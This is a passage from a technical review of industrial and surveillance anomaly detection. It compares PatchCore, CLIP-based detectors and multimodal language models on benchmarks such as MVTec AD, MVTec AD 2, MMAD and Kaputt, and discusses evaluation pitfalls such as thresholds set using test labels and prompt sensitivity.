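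*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a memory bank of some 200,000 vectors for a typical product, based on 200 to 300 training images of 224 by 224 pixels with 784 patches each. Roth and colleagues found that keeping 1% of the vectors lowered the image AUROC only from 99.1% to 99.0% and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds.

### Image scores, pixel scores and saturated benchmarks

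Those AUROC figures come from MVTec AD, the standard dataset, which the software company MVTec publishes. It has fifteen categories of objects and textures, with 3,629 defect-free training images and 1,725 test images. VisA, a later dataset, has twelve categories with more complex structure. It contains 8,659 training images and 2,162 test images. Researchers compute each measure for each category and average the results.

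Image-level AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate defective items from good ones. Pixel-level AUROC does the same for defective and normal pixels, so it measures how well the detector locates defects. Large defects dominate pixel-level AUROC because they contain more pixels. A detector that marks every pixel of a 10,000-pixel stain and none of a 100-pixel scratch has found 99% of the defective pixels but only one of the two defects.

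Per-region overlap corrects for this by computing the marked share of each defect separately and averaging the shares, which gives 50% here. AU-PRO averages this overlap over a range of false-positive rates (the share of normal pixels wrongly marked), from zero to a limit that is usually 30%. That limit is generous, since an inspector would have little use for a map that marks almost a third of a sound surface.

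On MVTec AD, PatchCore reached a pixel AUROC of 98.1% and a per-region overlap score of 93.5%. A version that combined three networks at higher resolution raised the image AUROC to 99.6%. The standard version misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, but Roth and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best threshold. Defects also appear in 1,258 of those images, a far larger share than on a production line.

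Little room for improvement remains on these collections. *NFAD* (2026) reports a perfect image AUROC for eight of MVTec AD's fifteen categories. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) note that the leading methods often differ by less than one point of AU-PRO, a gap that may be only random variation between training runs.

A detector with a near-perfect average AUROC can still miss defects. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained a recent detector that summarises the normal patterns within each image, rebuilds the image's features from that summary and flags whatever it can't rebuild. It reached an image AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD. But with a threshold set two standard deviations above the average score of normal images, it missed more than a third of the 250 images with the smallest defects. They pooled all the products for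 this test, so differences between products may explain some of the misses.

### What the harder collection shows

Heckler-Kram and colleagues built MVTec AD 2 so that benchmark scores would again show clear differences between methods. Its eight scenarios include transparent and overlapping objects, products whose normal appearance varies widely, and extremely small defects. MVTec withholds the correct answers for part of the test data and scores submissions on its own server, so nobody can tune a detector on those answers. The best methods in the original study scored below 60% average AU-PRO.

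Liang and Osorio Rivera also trained INP-Former on the new collection. With the default settings, its image AUROC was 63.4% overall and 46.1% for plastic wall plugs, slightly worse than guessing. AU-PRO fell from 95.0% on MVTec AD to 54.9%, and to 26.7% with a stricter limit of 5% wrongly marked pixels. By default, the detector summarises each image in six vectors, which works well on MVTec AD and VisA, but a single vector did better on the new collection. The results come from one training run per setting, but a 36-point drop in image AUROC is far too large to be noise.

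Low resolution is part of the problem. Liang and Osorio Rivera list PatchCore's AU-PRO on the hidden test images, with the 5% limit, as 28.8% for images 256 pixels wide and 41.9% at 512 pixels. A scratch that covers three pixels in the original can disappear when the image is shrunk to fit a network. Anyone testing a vision-language model on small defects should check how much the service shrinks images before passing them to the model.

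Lighting had a less consistent effect. Underexposed photographs lowered INP-Former's image AUROC by 4.0 points, while overexposed ones raised it by 1.1. Each product had only 4 to 12 normal images per lighting condition, so these differences are rough estimates.

### Describing damage in words

WinCLIP, which Jeong, Zou and colleagues published in 2023, needs no photographs of good items. It gives CLIP two groups of phrases, such as "a photo of a flawless bottle" and "a photo of a damaged bottle", and compares their text vectors with the image. It also slides windows of several sizes over the picture and repeats the comparison for each, which produces a map of suspicious areas. With s for the similarities and τ for the temperature, the anomaly score of a window is

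a = exp(s_damaged / τ) / [exp(s_normal / τ) + exp(s_damaged / τ)].

If τ is 0.01 and the whole bottle has a similarity of 0.26 to the normal phrases and 0.24 to the damaged ones, the score is 0.12. A window around the scratch leaves out most of the flawless surface, so its similarities might be 0.22 and 0.24, which give a score of 0.88.

If a few normal images are available, an extended version also compares windows with them, much as PatchCore does. *DriftAD* (2026), which proposes a newer method of this kind, reports results on MVTec AD for detectors given one normal image each. The table shows image AUROC in per cent for four of the products. AnomalyGPT, discussed below, adds a language model.

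| Product | PatchCore | WinCLIP | AnomalyGPT | DriftAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 99.4 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Cable | 88.8 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 93.7 |
| Capsule | 67.8 | 72.3 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| Carpet | 95.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

PatchCore can recognise damaged bottles after seeing only one good bottle, but one good capsule is far from enough for it to recognise damaged capsules, perhaps because a single example doesn't show how much good capsules vary. Adding text partly makes up for having so few examples.

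Patches and the word "damaged" carry little information about arrangement. PatchCore can match a patch to any entry in the bank, wherever that entry came from, so each patch of a misplaced label may still have a close match. MVTec uses the term "logical anomalies" for faults in which an allowed object is in a forbidden place or a required object is missing, and built a separate dataset, MVTec LOCO AD, that includes them.

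*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) compares detectors on logical anomalies, then repeats the comparison with the images darkened or zoomed out. CSAD and SALAD are specialised for these anomalies, and AnomalyCLIP is related to WinCLIP. The table gives image AUROC in per cent, averaged over five product categories.

| Method | Original images | 60% darker | Zoomed out by 15% |
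|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 74.4 | 61.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| The paper's own method | 94.9 | 94.4 | 93.0 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 72.7 | 57.3 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 57.3 | 55.4 | 53.5 |

AnomalyCLIP performs close to chance throughout. The specialist model that does best on the original images loses almost 36 points when the camera's view widens slightly, which a loose bracket could cause. The paper's own method loses little, but the method's designers also chose these changes, so other disturbances might affect it more.

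### Joining a defect detector to a language model

A user could in principle tell a generative model the missing rule, "each compartment must hold exactly one pin." The model could also explain its decision, which a heat map can't do. Two systems are designed to combine this flexibility with a detector's ability to find small damage.

AnomalyGPT, by Gu, Zhu and colleagues, contains a separate detector that compares patches of an image with text descriptions of normal and abnormal objects or, when normal images are available, with stored patches from those images. A small network converts the resulting anomaly map into vectors, which the language model receives along with the image and the question. The developers trained the system on artificially damaged images with matching answers so that it can detect and locate defects.

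Anomaly-OneVision, which Xu, Lo and colleagues published in 2025, builds the detector into the path from image to language model. It derives descriptions of normality and abnormality from the whole image, compares them with each patch, and gives extra weight to patches that look suspicious. The language model receives a summary of these patches along with the ordinary image features. Anomaly-OneVision doesn't need a normal reference image.

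The high AUROC of such a system may reflect little of its language model's ability. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *MMAD* that the usual tests of AnomalyGPT measure the attached detector. For example, AnomalyGPT's 90.1% on capsules in the table above could come entirely from the map, regardless of what the language model would write about the capsule.

### MMAD and the limits of general models

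Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the written answers with MMAD, a set of 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images. The images come from MVTec AD, MVTec LOCO AD, VisA and GoodsAD, a collection of packaged goods. GPT-4V wrote the questions after being given the correct labels and images with the defect outlined in red, and 26 people spent over 200 hours removing poor questions. By default, the model under test also gets one randomly chosen normal image for comparison.

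The seven question types appear in the table with accuracy in per cent. Guessing gives 50% on the first and 25% on the others.

| Question | Experts | Ordinary people | GPT-4o | InternVL2-76B | AnomalyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 95.2 | 86.9 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| What type of defect? | 75.0 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 27.5 |
| Where is it? | 92.3 | 85.6 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 28.0 |
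| What does it look like? | 83.3 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 66.3 | 36.9 |
| What effect might it have? | 94.2 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 80.5 | 32.1 |
| What product is this? | 86.1 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 86.4 | 29.8 |
| Details of the product | 80.4 | 69.7 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 35.8 |
| Average | 86.7 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 36.5 |

GPT-4o identified products better than the experts did, but was 27 points worse at telling whether they were defective. Its high score on the possible effects of defects has little to do with inspection, because someone who knows what a cable is for can guess what a cut in it would do. The experts' scores come from only 177 questions, about 25 per type, so small differences from them aren't meaningful. The 27-point gap is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

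AnomalyGPT did little better than guessing on most types, even though Jiang and colleagues adapted the first question to the format it had learned. They attribute this to overfitting on a small set of fixed questions and answers.

#### Do reference images help?

A normal reference image gave most of the models little help, even when Jiang and colleagues chose the most similar image instead of a random one. On the first question, the reference raised InternVL2-76B's accuracy from 64.3% to 69.2% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 58.4% to 62.2%, but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 60.3% to 56.8%. Adding more normal images helped InternVL2-76B only a little more, and some of its scores fell with more than eight. PatchCore, by contrast, benefits from more normal images because each one makes its bank more complete.

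Written information about each product and its typical defects improved the models' ability to name the defect by 17 to 20 points, but it had no consistent effect on whether they noticed one. This is understandable, because a list of possible defects narrows the choice but doesn't make a faint scratch easier to see.

Jiang and colleagues also gave InternVL2-40B images with a detector's findings drawn on them. Outlines and highlights from PatchCore or AnomalyCLIP lowered its accuracy on the first question by 4 to 13 points, partly because these detectors also produce a map for items without defects, and the model mistook the marked area for a defect. When they instead described the defect's true location and size in words, accuracy rose by 25 points. A language model can evidently use a reliable detector, but someone has to decide when to show it the detector's map.

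MMAD tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so we can't judge from its scores how well today's models inspect products. *RobustMAD* (2026) also criticises MMAD's multiple-choice format, because inspectors ask open questions and because asking what type of defect a product has reveals that it has one.

### Putting both kinds of system on the same scale

GPT-4o's 74.9% on MMAD is not comparable with the 99% of PatchCore, a specialist detector, because most of GPT-4o's score comes from naming and describing things. Only MMAD's first question concerns detection. MMAD scores that question by averaging the accuracy on normal and on defective images, which equals the AUROC of a curve that joins a single operating point to the corners of the plot. In that limited sense, GPT-4o's AUROC is 68.6%.

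GPT-4o had one normal image for reference, while PatchCore had about 240 per product. With a single reference image, PatchCore's AUROC on capsules was 67.8%. MMAD also includes logical anomalies, on which PatchCore does much worse than on scratches.

A usable comparison would follow the checklist in the previous section, with two additions. Both systems would get the same normal images, starting with a single image and increasing to the full training set. The generative model would also get the written specification, since its ability to use one is the main reason to consider it. If each system's threshold were set to reject, say, 2% of good items, one could count the defects each system catches for each product.

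The closest thing to a direct comparison is Amazon's *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025), which collected 238,421 photographs of 48,376 retail items lying in trays in random positions, with up to three reference images per item. *Kaputt* tested anomaly detectors and vision-language models, both commercial and open, on the same data. None exceeded an AUROC of 56.96%, while classifiers trained on thousands of labelled defects reached 94.27%.

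So the photographs contain enough information to find most defects, but models with only a few reference images or general knowledge could not extract it. An item seen from the back differs from its reference photograph far more than a dented item does. The supervised result may be slightly too high, because Höfer and colleagues used a trained classifier to find some of the defects in the collection, and it would have missed the ones that are hard for such classifiers. This probably doesn't explain a gap of 37 points, though.

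Older specialized methods such as PatchCore therefore achieve near-perfect scores when the camera is fixed, there is one known product, and many defect-free examples are available. In other conditions, having examples of the defects matters more than choosing between PatchCore and a general model.

### Unusual events in surveillance video

Enthusiasm for general models in this field began with examples rather than measurements. In 2023, Cao, Xu and colleagues claimed in the title of their GPT-4V study that the model "takes the lead" in anomaly detection. Jiang and colleagues count the study among reports based on a few examples, with no quantitative results. Such examples can show that a model can describe a fault or an accident, but not how many it would miss.

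In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) counted the anomalies that a model missed in video. They tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small and inexpensive. They cut the test videos of two collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one, two or three seconds, and counted a clip as anomalous if at least one of its frames was. The model had to answer 1 for an anomaly or 0 for normal behaviour.

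They varied the prompt instead. They wrote one themselves, and versions of ChatGPT and Gemini wrote twelve more in short, medium and long forms. Each prompt had a second version that listed the kinds of event that count as anomalous in the collection, such as fighting. In the table, anomalous clips are the positive class.

| Videos, prompt and clip length | Events listed? | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
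|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, medium prompt by ChatGPT, 3 s | No | 100 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| The same | Yes | 81.2 | 53.3 | 0.64 |
| ShanghaiTech, long prompt by ChatGPT, 3 s | Yes | 90.3 | 8.9 | 0.16 |
| CHAD, long prompt by Gemini, 2 s | No | 92.9 | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| The same | Yes | 90.2 | 33.6 | 0.48 |

Without the list, the model labeled nearly everything normal, and its recall stayed below 18% with every prompt. With the list and the best prompt, it found about half of the anomalous clips in ShanghaiTech and a third of those in CHAD. These are the best results from many combinations, picked after the test. More detail in the prompt didn't reliably help. The same version of ChatGPT wrote the first and third prompts in the table, but with the longer one the model missed most of the anomalies it found with the shorter one. With Yao and colleagues' own prompt, adding the list even lowered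 recall on CHAD's three-second clips, from 7.8% to 6.7%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the events but lacks the confidence to report them. At least part of the effect has a simpler explanation. ShanghaiTech shows a university campus where cycling counts as an anomaly, but several of the prompts describe ordinary daily activities as normal. A model that does not flag a cyclist under those prompts has followed its instructions correctly. The list of events defines what counts as an anomaly for this camera, just as a product specification defines whether a seam counts as a defect.

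High precision on test videos would not carry over to a real camera, where unusual events are much rarer. If 40% of the ShanghaiTech clips are anomalous, the best prompt's precision and recall imply that it flags about 8% of normal clips. A camera produces 28,800 three-second clips a day, so the system would raise around 2,400 false alarms.

The study reports no results for a conventional detector, so it doesn't show whether one would do better on the same clips. Roth and colleagues reported a pixel-level AUROC of 91.8% for PatchCore on a reduced version of ShanghaiTech, but that measures how well it locates anomalies across all thresholds. Comparing PatchCore with the study's results would require turning its frame scores into one decision per clip, using a threshold set on normal footage, and counting alarms and misses as the study did.
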